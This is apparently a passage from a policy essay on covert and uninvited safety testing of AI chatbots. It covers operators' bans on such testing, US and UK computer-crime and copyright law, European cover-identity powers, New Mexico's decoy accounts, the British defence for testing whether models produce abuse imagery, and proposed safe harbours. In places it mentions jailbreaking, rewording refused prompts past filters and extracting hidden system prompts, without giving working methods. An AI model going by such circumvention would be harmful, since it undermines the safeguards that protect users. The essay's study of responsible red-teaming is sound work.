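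Somebody also has to watch while the test runs. The Princeton team's software could contact websites faster than the researchers could learn how recipients were reacting. If they had sent 20 emails, waited and telephoned a few recipients, they would probably have discovered the fear of lawsuits before it spread. With an AI agent, the person watching needs to be able to cut its connection immediately, because reading the logs the next day is too late to stop an email.

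False alarms need to be corrected within minutes if a parent or the police are involved. The Minnesota researchers quickly corrected their code but left the maintainers to find out about the experiment later. The Princeton team took days to send its correction, partly because it wanted email operators' advice before sending another mass email. Both teams could have written an honest explanation before they started and had it ready to send.

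### When the alarm itself needs testing

These precautions conflict with one important kind of test. Common Sense Media could not have discovered the missing parental alerts if its testers had stopped before an alert was due. OpenAI can examine its own records, but parents have good reason to want someone else to check that the alerts work.

A small covert test of parental alerts can be justified. A colleague can act as the parent, which leaves the reviewers as the main people at risk, and the test can use very few false crises. If alerts worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, the chance that three properly linked accounts would all fail to send an alert would be 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. Three failures in three attempts would therefore be enough to reject a claim of 95% reliability. Measuring the exact failure rate would take many more conversations, but a tester who finds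 a gross failure can report it and leave the measurement to the operator.

A tester can run the conversations one at a time, which keeps them from arriving in the queue together, and stop when the answer is clear. If the first alerts arrive promptly, there is less reason to continue, and more tests would take up the time of a team that is doing its job.

The same reasoning does not apply to the police. An outside tester can't get consent from the officers who might respond, the neighbours who might see them arrive or a stranger they might mistake for the suspect. She also can't be sure of cancelling the call in time. Tumbler Ridge showed that this part of the system badly needs scrutiny, but staff in that case had already seen the attacker's chats. The failure was in what people decided to do about them. An independent examiner can study such decisions without staging a new threat, by reading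 past cases and judging which ones the company should have reported.

If an examiner still needs to test the whole chain, the operator can run a drill, as employers do with phishing tests. The reviewers would handle the case as usual, and a senior manager who knew which case was false would stop their report before it reached the police. To test the last step as well, the operator would have to arrange the drill with a police force and agree on an officer to receive the report. The reviewers might still spend an unpleasant half-hour believing in a threat that did not exist, so the operator should tell them it was a drill as soon as they have made their decision.

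## OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing, and the law

An operator can authorise a drill on its own crisis team, but outsiders who test ChatGPT's safety without an invitation break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The policies already contained both phrases in October 2025.

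### What the policies allow

OpenAI defines neither "unsolicited" nor "safety testing". In ordinary English, the phrase covers any attempt to find out whether ChatGPT might harm someone, if OpenAI didn't ask for it. Yet the document that contains the ban also allows people to use OpenAI's models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking".

The permission probably doesn't lift the separate ban on safety testing. It comes near the end of a set of restrictions on using OpenAI's models to train rival ones and applies "within these boundaries", so it most naturally means that those restrictions don't stop anyone from comparing models. A tester could argue that a safety benchmark is still a benchmark, and that courts often read unclear wording against the company that drafted it. But a specific ban usually prevails over a general permission, so a cautious tester would assume that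 the ban applies.

| What an outsider does with ChatGPT | How the policies most naturally apply |
|---|---|
| Scores its arithmetic or coding on standard questions | Permitted, unless the results help to train a rival model |
| Checks its answers about voting rules | Probably permitted, though OpenAI could call this safety testing |
| Poses as a distressed 13-year-old to see whether it offers a hotline | Breaks the ban, unless OpenAI requested or approved the test |
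| Rewords a refused request until a filter lets it through | Breaks the bans on safety testing and on circumvention |
| Tests under a written exception from OpenAI | Permitted for the approved partner and use, on the agreed conditions |

The arithmetic and school-science questions in the Stanford comparison of chatbots with their APIs are ordinary benchmarking. But the study also measured social stereotyping, which OpenAI could reasonably class as safety testing.

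A permitted test can also become a breach later if someone uses the results to train a competing model. The restriction covers scoring guides, labels and rankings as well as the chatbot's answers, and it applies to people who prepare this material for someone else's model. Under these rules, Meta would have to keep ChatGPT's answers away from anyone writing scoring guides to train Meta's own model, even if it never trained the model on those answers.

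To get an exception, a tester has to approach OpenAI, which considers who is asking, what they propose to do, and what safeguards and commitments they offer. OpenAI therefore knows about the test in advance. It also invites some testing through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a safety fault qualifies only if an attacker could exploit it to cause material harm and there are clear steps OpenAI could take to fix it. A trick that makes ChatGPT leak a user's files might qualify, but a reply that leaves out a crisis hotline probably wouldn't, because it involves no attacker.

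OpenAI's rules forbid uninvited safety testing, but the company welcomed independent evaluation in its reply to Common Sense Media. To be consistent, it should explain which uninvited testers it won't act against.

### Anthropic, Google and Character.AI

Google and Anthropic aim their rules more at particular techniques. Google's general terms, as revised in May 2024, treat jailbreaking (wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards) as abuse of the service, except within Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes. Its separate policy on generative AI, revised later that year, allows for exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids bypassing Claude's guardrails to obtain harmful output unless the company permits it.

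Asking Gemini or Claude a plain question about self-harm, to see whether it offers a hotline, would not obviously break those particular rules. Under OpenAI's wording, the same question is a breach if the purpose is to test safety. Giving a false age can break a company's terms even without a clause about safety testing, because companies generally require accurate account details. Character.AI told WIRED that Meta's fake teenage accounts violated its terms.

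### Why operators restrict testing

Operators have several reasons for these rules. An exemption for anyone who claims to be testing would also protect attackers, who can send identical prompts. OpenAI also worries about copying, and says in its policies that training another model on its outputs can transfer capabilities without their safeguards. High-volume testing costs money, which could make it harder to offer free or cheap services to everyone else. A recorded failure can also become evidence in a lawsuit.

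These reasons justify some of the rules better than others. The difficulty of recognising attackers supports a ban on circumvention, but it is a poor reason to forbid testing whether a chatbot will suggest a helpline, since the result is no use to an attacker. The training restrictions already deal with copying, and rate limits deal with cost. Legal exposure is a reason for a company to dislike testing, but customers may have good reason to want the evidence it produces.

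Critics such as Longpre and colleagues object that companies should not decide who examines them. A company that grants exceptions case by case can favour testers it expects to be lenient, and testers who will need another exception have a reason to go easy on the company. This could happen even if OpenAI acted in good faith. But an outside body could choose the testers instead, so the objection doesn't show that everyone should be free to test as they like.

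### Losing the account

The most likely consequence of breaking the rules is account suspension, which a company can impose without going to court. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes monitoring by automated systems and human reviewers. Under OpenAI's usage policies, people who break the rules may lose access and can appeal.

Researchers have lost accounts in this way. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator could produce images resembling copyrighted films. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. A team studying jailbreaking left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. The team tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard without reporting any trouble.

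Suspending testers can therefore distort what the public learns. A company that suspends them quickly may be left out of a comparison that makes its more tolerant competitors look bad. Even within one test, the accounts that send the most alarming prompts are likely to be suspended first, so the tester's results come mostly from milder conversations. Suspension may also end an academic's unrelated projects that depend on the same account.

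### A claim for breach of contract

The operator could also sue. In general, it would have to show that the tester agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Someone who opened an account and clicked "accept" clearly agreed. Figueira and colleagues used no accounts, so an operator would have more trouble proving that they had agreed to terms linked on the page.

The loss is usually harder to prove. A few thousand prompts cost a large operator very little, and a tester with a paid account has covered some of that. The larger loss would come after publication, if worried parents cancel their subscriptions. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT, over losses of this kind. X alleged that the group had broken its terms by using automated tools to collect posts for reports on hate speech, and that the reports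 had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

The ruling doesn't make contracts unenforceable against testers. A company that sued only for the cost of the computing would have a more conventional claim, but it would hardly be worth the legal fees. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter a small charity, which would have to pay for a defence before it could win.

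### Computer-crime law in the United States

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorised access. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to address computer break-ins. If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, entering a false age on a site that forbids it could be a federal crime.

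Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, and several other plaintiffs sued the government in 2016. Before running an experiment, Wilson and Mislove wanted a court to decide whether they could be prosecuted for it. They planned to invent job seekers and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, then check whether the sites' software ranked candidates differently by race, gender or age. The sites' terms forbade false profiles. They intended to pay any required fees and to state in every profile and advertisement that the person or job was not real. A senior Justice Department official said he did not expect a prosecution over such research, but he did not rule one out.

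In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. The judge distinguished the open parts of the internet from private areas behind a barrier such as a password, and decided that terms of service are not such a barrier. They are often long, change frequently and go mostly unread, so they give people poor warning that they are about to commit a crime. Enforcing them through criminal law would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". Courts also choose the narrower reading of an ambiguous criminal statute, especially if the broader one might violate free speech.

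Other courts don't have to follow the judge's reasoning. Two years earlier, the same court had concluded that the CFAA did prohibit the fictitious accounts, as ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* recounts. The ACLU of D.C., which represented the plaintiffs, called the 2020 ruling a victory but acknowledged that it was one judge's opinion. The judge dismissed the case as moot after deciding that the research was not criminal, but noted that breaking the terms might still have consequences under civil law.

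The Supreme Court interpreted the CFAA the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use for work. The ACLU (2020) urged the justices not to extend the law to website terms, arguing that online tests are necessary to uncover discrimination. The Court sided with Van Buren by six votes to three. It decided that a person exceeds authorised access by entering part of a computer that is closed to him, but not by using an open part for a forbidden purpose.

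In *Van Buren*, the Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The gate is up for a tester who reads the replies to her own ChatGPT account, even if OpenAI dislikes her reasons. It would be down if she found a way into another customer's conversations. But the justices expressly declined to decide whether a contract alone can lower the gate, so the decision supports the *Sandvig* ruling without confirming it.

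In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It also said that breaking terms of service, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, is not enough on its own to justify a charge. The second assurance is more useful to most chatbot testers, because the department defines security research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". A prosecutor might not count a chatbot encouraging a child's eating disorder as a security flaw, however serious the fault. The policy binds only federal prosecutors and could be changed later. It doesn't protect testers from state laws or private lawsuits, and other criminal laws, such as those on child abuse images, apply even to testing that the terms of service allow.

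Testers take a greater legal risk if they continue after a company has told them to stop. The judge in *Sandvig* did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter makes later visits unauthorised, but a federal appeals court held in 2016, in a case brought by Facebook, that people can break the CFAA by continuing to use a company's service after it has explicitly withdrawn permission. The 2022 policy treats a clear written demand similarly if the user has received and understood it. Someone who opens a second account after a ban is therefore in a weaker position than someone who has only given a false age.

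### Computer-crime law in Britain

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. It was written without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards.

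Such a defence would help people who look for security vulnerabilities, but AI testers would face the same problem of definition as in the United States. A law written around vulnerabilities might protect someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing private data but not someone who checks how it talks to a lonely teenager. The second tester is less likely to need the defence because she has only used a public service, but she would still need a court to agree that her access was authorised.

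### The request for a copyright exemption

American researchers also feared Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A prompt that gets past a chatbot's filters could look like a way of bypassing such a lock. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one already covers good-faith security research.

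In 2023 a petitioner asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, including academics and the security company HackerOne, wanted to broaden it to "trustworthiness" research, including work on discrimination and harmful output. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the office thought the research valuable and probably already lawful under section 1201, so an exemption would not solve the problem supporters described.

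It considered three kinds of obstacle:

- An account login is a real lock, but a tester who signs up and enters a valid password has not picked it, even if she breaks the terms or has returned after a ban.
- A rate limit only requires users to send fewer prompts, and OpenAI itself explains how to add delays to stay within one.
- Filters and safety training let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts, so they don't control access in the way that the law means. The system also processes a cleverly worded prompt like any other.

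The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, supported an exemption. It agreed about accounts and rate limits but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would break the law. A tester who seeks the system prompt therefore faces more legal uncertainty than one who records ordinary replies.

The office concluded that the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' control over their own services. Some of the exemption's supporters had acknowledged in an academic paper that legal protection would not stop a company from suspending accounts. The office also worried that an exemption might make unexempted research look illegal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasoning "actually good news", but the good news is limited to one law.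 A court could still disagree with the office, and the office's opinion has no effect on a contract.

The next round of exemptions has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the filing period for new petitions closed in August 2026, and the first comments on ten proposed classes are due on 7 December. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, which it will review from scratch, so the protection for security research should continue until October 2030.

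### The New York Times and the charge of hacking

OpenAI has accused one uninvited tester of hacking. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and attached more than 100 pages of examples in which ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) quotes OpenAI's filing, which alleges that the newspaper "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". The company also complained of "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use", according to Reuters' *OpenAI says New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT to build copyright lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law.

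The Times answered that it had only given ChatGPT the first few words or sentences of its own articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the newspaper accused OpenAI of treating the detection of copying as the wrongdoing. By this account, the newspaper hadn't entered a closed part of OpenAI's computers, and typing the opening of an article to see whether a chatbot continues it involves little deception.

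In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he relied partly on the newspapers' examples in finding it plausible that ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright. He did not need to decide whether the Times had hacked anything, because OpenAI had used that accusation to attack the evidence and had not brought it as a legal claim.

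The ruling shows that a company can't get a court to disregard a test at the start of a lawsuit just by complaining that the tester broke its terms. It doesn't show that the method was fair, because at that stage a judge asks whether the allegations are plausible. OpenAI can still argue later that ordinary readers don't use ChatGPT in this way. That is a reasonable argument about how often copying happens, but a weak one about whether ChatGPT can copy an article at all.

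### Whether clicking "accept" creates a duty not to test

These legal questions do not settle whether it is wrong for a tester to break the terms. The Princeton privacy emails frightened bloggers whether or not sending them was illegal, and someone can have a good reason to break a contract.

Clicking "accept" is a kind of promise, and the operator provides the service partly in return for it. Most users have the excuse that they never read the terms, but a professional tester has probably looked up the rule on testing before she clicks. If so, she is making a promise she already intends to break, which is a small deception in addition to any false name or age she gives.

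But the promise is a weak one. The tester can't negotiate the terms, and she can't switch to Gemini as an ordinary customer could, because testing Gemini won't show her how ChatGPT treats teenagers. The promise also affects people who never made it, such as parents who want to know whether the product is safe. Suppose Havens Realty had made every applicant tick a box saying she was not a fair-housing tester. Sylvia Coleman would have had to lie to see an apartment, but few people would think the box entitled Havens to discriminate undetected.

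A chatbot tester doesn't have Coleman's statutory right to a truthful answer, so they usually have to justify the broken promise by the importance of the question. Finding out whether a chatbot helps a 13-year-old to starve herself is important enough, but finding out whether it can be made to swear probably isn't.

The terms also contain rules with different purposes, and a good reason for breaking one doesn't justify breaking the rest. Rate limits protect other customers, and the ban on circumvention helps keep dangerous instructions from people who would use them. A tester checking for crisis hotlines can obey both. Wilson and Mislove similarly planned to break the rule against false profiles but to pay the fees and label the profiles so that no real employer wasted time on them. A ban on unsolicited safety testing is easier to justify breaking, because once the other rules have dealt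 with misuse, copying and cost, it mainly adds the company's power to choose who tests its services.

OpenAI's policies describe its rules as "no substitute" for professional duties or ethical obligations. The company presumably meant that users have duties beyond its rules, not that those duties excuse breaking the rules. Still, a paediatrician who hears from several patients that ChatGPT has been giving them diet plans could reasonably think her professional duties require her to investigate.

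Her promise should still affect how she runs the test. She ought to ask permission if asking wouldn't spoil it, particularly if the operator has a record of approving critical testers quickly and letting them publish. If she goes ahead without permission, she should break no more of the terms than the test requires, and she can't claim injustice merely because OpenAI closes her account. If she then opened another, she would be deceiving OpenAI again, after it had refused her personally, and taking a greater legal risk. That might be worth doing if children were in danger and nobody else could finish the work. Usually she can publish the results she already has and tell readers that OpenAI stopped the test.

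## Regulators and authorised testers who use false identities

A private tester must decide for herself whether her research question justifies breaking her promise to follow OpenAI's terms. Legislatures have already made this kind of decision for some public officials. European inspectors may buy products under false names, and Britain has passed a law that lets ministers authorise people to make images that it would otherwise be a crime to make. These laws partly replace the operator's consent.

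### Cover identities in European law

Regulation 2019/1020 governs market surveillance, which means checking that products sold in the European Union comply with EU rules. Article 14 lets national market surveillance authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity and inspect them for evidence. For example, a toy inspector can buy a doll online as an ordinary customer, so the seller cannot pick out a good one for her. The official EUR-Lex summary lists this power alongside unannounced inspections and orders to withdraw a product.

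Article 74 of the EU's AI Act extends this regulation to AI systems by counting them as "products", and it lets authorities use the sampling power remotely. This seems to mean that an inspector can acquire a sample of a chatbot by opening an account, though the Act doesn't say so. The operator can also change the chatbot that same afternoon, whereas a doll stays as it was when the inspector bought it. The inspector's sample is therefore a dated record of the replies and the account's settings, and the operator could argue that this record describes a product that no longer exists.

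It is also unclear how much an inspector may invent. The power to use a cover identity must allow a false name, or it would be useless. It probably also allows a false age, since an inspector may have no other way to sample the teenage version of a service. But Article 14 requires authorities to act proportionately, and a court could reasonably be stricter about a faked suicidal crisis than about a false birthdate.

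For a service such as ChatGPT, where one company developed both the model and the product, the AI Act gives these powers to the European Commission's AI Office. If a small firm builds a companion app on somebody else's model, the national authority would normally do the testing.

The sampling power is useful only where the AI Act already imposes a duty that the operator might be breaking. Article 74 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, along with the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The ban on systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour harmfully has applied since February 2025. The 2024 text set August 2026 for most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built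 into regulated products. An ordinary chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so a postponement would matter much less for tests of how it treats children.

Regulation 2017/2394, on consumer protection, applies more easily to an online service. Article 9 covers services as well as goods, and the European Parliament's summary describes a power to make test purchases, "where necessary, under a cover identity". EU Monitor, a website that follows EU legislation, gives the examples of checking whether a shop discriminates by country or honours the right to return goods. An authority could also use this power to test a chatbot company whose advertised parental alerts never arrive, because a false claim about a product can break consumer law. The company might object that opening a free account isn't a purchase. The authority could avoid this objection by paying for a subscription, but it would then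 learn less about the free version.

Under the law's words "where necessary", authorities may use a false identity only when they need one, a condition that researchers have had to impose on themselves. Authorities can often meet it, because a company that recognises them may clean up what they will see before they look, as Meta did in Japan.

An authority with this power may lack the staff to use it. The Commission's 2024 report on the consumer regulation, reproduced by EU Monitor, has headings on national authorities' lack of capacity to detect new infringements, lengthy procedures, and the difficulty of dealing with traders outside the Union. The last problem could apply to most of the largest chatbot companies, which are American.

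### New Mexico's decoy accounts

In December 2023 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. His investigators had opened decoy accounts in the names of invented children aged 14 or younger and recorded what the accounts received. According to the state's complaint, Meta's software showed the accounts sexual material that the "child" had shown no interest in, and adults found the accounts and propositioned them. In May 2024 the state announced the arrest of three men who had solicited the decoys.

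Meta called the investigation ethically compromised and accused the state of choosing its evidence selectively. The ethical charge deserves consideration even though the investigators worked for the government. A decoy account on a social network usually interacts with real people, unlike one on ChatGPT. If investigators use a real child's photograph on the account, they expose that child to strangers. If they find a man who is abusing a child and delay reporting him to protect the investigation, they leave the child at risk of further abuse.

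Entrapment is a weaker objection in a case against the company than in one against the arrested men. It can protect a defendant whom the state induced to commit a crime, so the men might have raised it. The case against Meta concerned what its own systems had recommended and whom they had allowed to make contact. Investigators could still bias the results, for example by accepting every friend request from an adult and then complaining that the software suggested more adults. To rule this out, they would need a log of everything the decoy did as well as everything it received.

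The investigators' public office did not exempt them from Meta's own rules either. In 2018, Facebook told the police in Memphis, Tennessee, to stop using fake accounts because its ban applied to police too. An investigator can lawfully ignore such a ban in many cases, but the company can still close the account.

The state has won $942 million so far. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a jury found Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, and returned a $375 million verdict. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to take measures to protect its youngest users. Torrez says the money will go to young people's mental health and to education about social media, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026). The total is about six days' profit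 for Meta, based on the roughly $60 billion for 2025 reported in Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said after the jury's verdict that it would appeal.

The result doesn't mean the court approved every step the investigators took. The jury also heard testimony and saw Meta's internal documents, and its verdict doesn't show how much the decoy accounts contributed. The decoys could show what a new account in a child's name received, but they couldn't prove harm to mental health because the children weren't real. The lawsuit then let the state compare what the accounts received with what Meta's staff had written to each other, which a charity that only publishes a report can't do.

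### Images that are illegal to create

New Mexico's investigators mostly had to wait and record what they received. By contrast, a test of whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) creates the illegal image if the safeguards fail.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that possessing or creating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, and that using such material, "even simulated", to red team models is therefore illegal too. The company says this makes its safeguards harder to test thoroughly.

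The law is more complicated than OpenAI's account of it. US federal statutes cover computer-made child abuse images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. But in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban that covered images made without any real child. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images, but left charges of producing and distributing them in place. British law leaves less room for such legal challenges. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two countries' approaches.

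These exceptions are of little use to a tester. She can't know whether an image will look real or resemble an actual child until it appears, and by then she may have produced it as well as possessed it. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise a company against relying on the exceptions for a testing programme.

OpenAI says that it immediately bans accounts that request child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and that it reports both the requests and the material itself to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. A private tester who covertly requested CSAM would therefore also trigger a real report, and the center's staff would have to deal with it even though it concerned a researcher.

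Developers can check some safeguards without making new images. OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for unknown ones. A developer can also measure how often its filters stop a written request before it reaches the model. These checks don't show what the model would produce if a request got through. OpenAI therefore wants clearer legal protection, and has supported a New York bill that would cover responsible efforts to detect and reduce such material.

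### The British testing defence

British testers have faced the same obstacle. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office wrote that companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI could produce CSAM, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Meanwhile, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The percentage increase given in the factsheet implies that the charity identified 13 in 2024.

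In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for authorised testers. Introducing it in the House of Lords, the minister Lord Hanson said that testers could otherwise face prosecution if they created illegal images, as Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. The proposal became section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The section came into force on 29 June, but that did not authorise anyone to test. Three things have to happen:

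1. The Secretary of State drafts regulations that create the defence, and Parliament approves them.
2. The Secretary of State authorises a particular tester, with conditions. Parliament doesn't vote on this.
3. The tester keeps to the authorisation, and can then rely on the defence if charged with one of the offences that the Act lists.

The Home Office's factsheet, published in May, does not name any authorised testers or give a date for the regulations. A charity that relied on section 111 alone to start testing would have no defence under that section.

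Besides images of children, the list of offences includes extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and the possession of manuals on abusing children. In a letter to another peer, *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, Hanson explained that the wider defence would also cover tests of whether an AI gives advice on grooming. The defence is therefore relevant even to chatbots that can't generate images.

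Hanson, a minister, promised the Lords "rigorous oversight" of testing and mandatory safeguards. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a planned group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the researchers, who may find the work distressing. The Act itself guarantees much less. The quality of the oversight will depend on regulations that ministers write, which "may" allow for conditions, for suspending or withdrawing an authorisation, for fees, and for fines if a tester breaks the rules.

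The scheme is also voluntary. According to BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, technology firms and child-safety charities would be able to test models before release. When asked in a parliamentary question about making AI testing a legal requirement, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the bill would ensure developers "can" test their models, but did not commit to compelling them (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Developers with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to apply.

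Section 111 does not require the operator to know about a test, so ministers could in principle authorise a charity to test a chatbot covertly. This would be unwise for tests involving images, because the defence protects only the authorised tester, and only under British law. If a British charity got an American service to produce an illegal image, the operator might be storing it on a computer in Virginia, without authorisation and without knowing why it was there. The operator might then report the charity. The charity and the operator would be far safer arranging the test together on an isolated copy of the system. The test would no longer be secret, but secrecy matters much less for testing what a model can produce than for testing how a company treats its customers.

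Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, already has its own defence for handling such images, but its authority over AI services is less complete. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to extend online-safety duties and Ofcom's powers to AI services that generate illegal content. By 31 December 2026, ministers must either put draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress. In November a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in British AI regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)).

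### What public authority adds and costs

The objection that testers appoint themselves doesn't apply to those with public authority. The EU let inspectors use cover identities through a published law that companies could read and lobby against. This comes close to meeting Bok's requirement that people be able to debate a deceptive practice before officials adopt it. An operator that sells in Europe therefore can't fairly complain that it never agreed to the possibility of a covert test, though it can complain if the test is badly run.

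Legal authorisation doesn't replace the consent of everyone a test affects. A crisis reviewer who reads an invented suicide note is just as alarmed whether an inspector or a charity wrote it, so inspectors need to take the same precautions as private testers.

Authorisation also makes it possible to stop a tester who behaves badly. A minister can withdraw a British authorisation, and a court can review what a European inspector did. In return for this oversight, the tester gets legal protection that a private company can't offer. OpenAI's agreement not to sue a researcher, for example, doesn't prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

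The most obvious drawback is delay. Section 111 commenced seven and a half months after it was proposed, and it only grants a power to make regulations. New Mexico's case took two years and eight months from the complaint to the judge's August decision. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and published the results in less than three months. A company can replace a chatbot's model several times during a public case, so the judgment may concern a product that nobody uses any more.

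Authorisation also leaves the choice of targets and testers to politicians. New Mexico's attorney general is elected, and suing Meta probably lost him few votes. Political pressure can also prevent testing, as when doctors' protests led the US health department to drop its planned survey. In Britain, a minister who wants AI companies to invest would decide which of their critics may test for illegal material, and Parliament would have no vote on a refusal.

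Officials can do more harm with false identities than most private testers can, because they may have powers such as arrest. In 2018 a federal judge found that Memphis police had violated a court order against political surveillance, partly by using a fake Facebook account under the name Bob Smith to watch activists. An inspector should therefore need a defined purpose before creating a false identity, and should not keep the information gathered with it for unrelated investigations.

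### Whether private testers should meet the same conditions

Requiring private testers to get a public licence would remove much of their value, partly because they can now examine products that no regulator has thought about or that a government would rather leave alone. A parent who enters a false age to test a chatbot shouldn't need government permission.

Private testers can still adopt most of the conditions without the licence. An organisation can write down its purpose before it starts, name a person responsible for the test, log what its accounts did, and promise not to use the results for anything else. Meta's promise about Cannes was narrower and would not have met that last condition. The conditions take a careful tester little effort, and they give an operator something to check afterwards. They should become stricter as a test comes closer to involving other people. A tester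 who feigns crises for a month needs a named supervisor, which would hardly be necessary for asking twenty questions about homework.

Private testers checking for child abuse imagery should meet all of these conditions, including getting permission. An image can harm a real child if it uses her likeness, and a leak would spread it beyond anyone's control. Good motives and a careful report would not undo either harm. A charity that suspects a model of producing such images should report its reasons to the operator or the Internet Watch Foundation, and leave the proof to someone with legal authority to obtain it.

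## Safe harbours, flaw reports and the safeguards operators can expect

Few private testers will hold a minister's authorisation, and an operator can close their accounts or threaten to sue them even if they have behaved well. An operator could instead offer a safe harbour, a promise made in advance not to take such action against careful testers. Researchers proposed terms for this promise in 2024, and since January 2026 companies have been able to adopt a ready-made version of part of it.

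### Two promises

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers for two promises. Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney had banned, was a co-author.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their access as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbade the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it wrongly suspended. The promise about accounts matters more to most testers, because they are more likely to be suspended than sued.

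In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

These promises give researchers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves, so either could have read a critical report and then ruled that the researcher didn't qualify. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers' conduct to be judged after the test, by a standard that the company didn't control. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also favour judging testers afterwards. They would protect testers from both lawsuits and suspensions if the testers could show that they had followed disclosed rules of engagement,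 reported responsibly, misused no sensitive information and broken no other law.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. The same caution applies to covert tests. If a tester's fake threat sent the police to a stranger's house, the stranger should still be able to claim damages from the tester, whatever an AI company had promised her.

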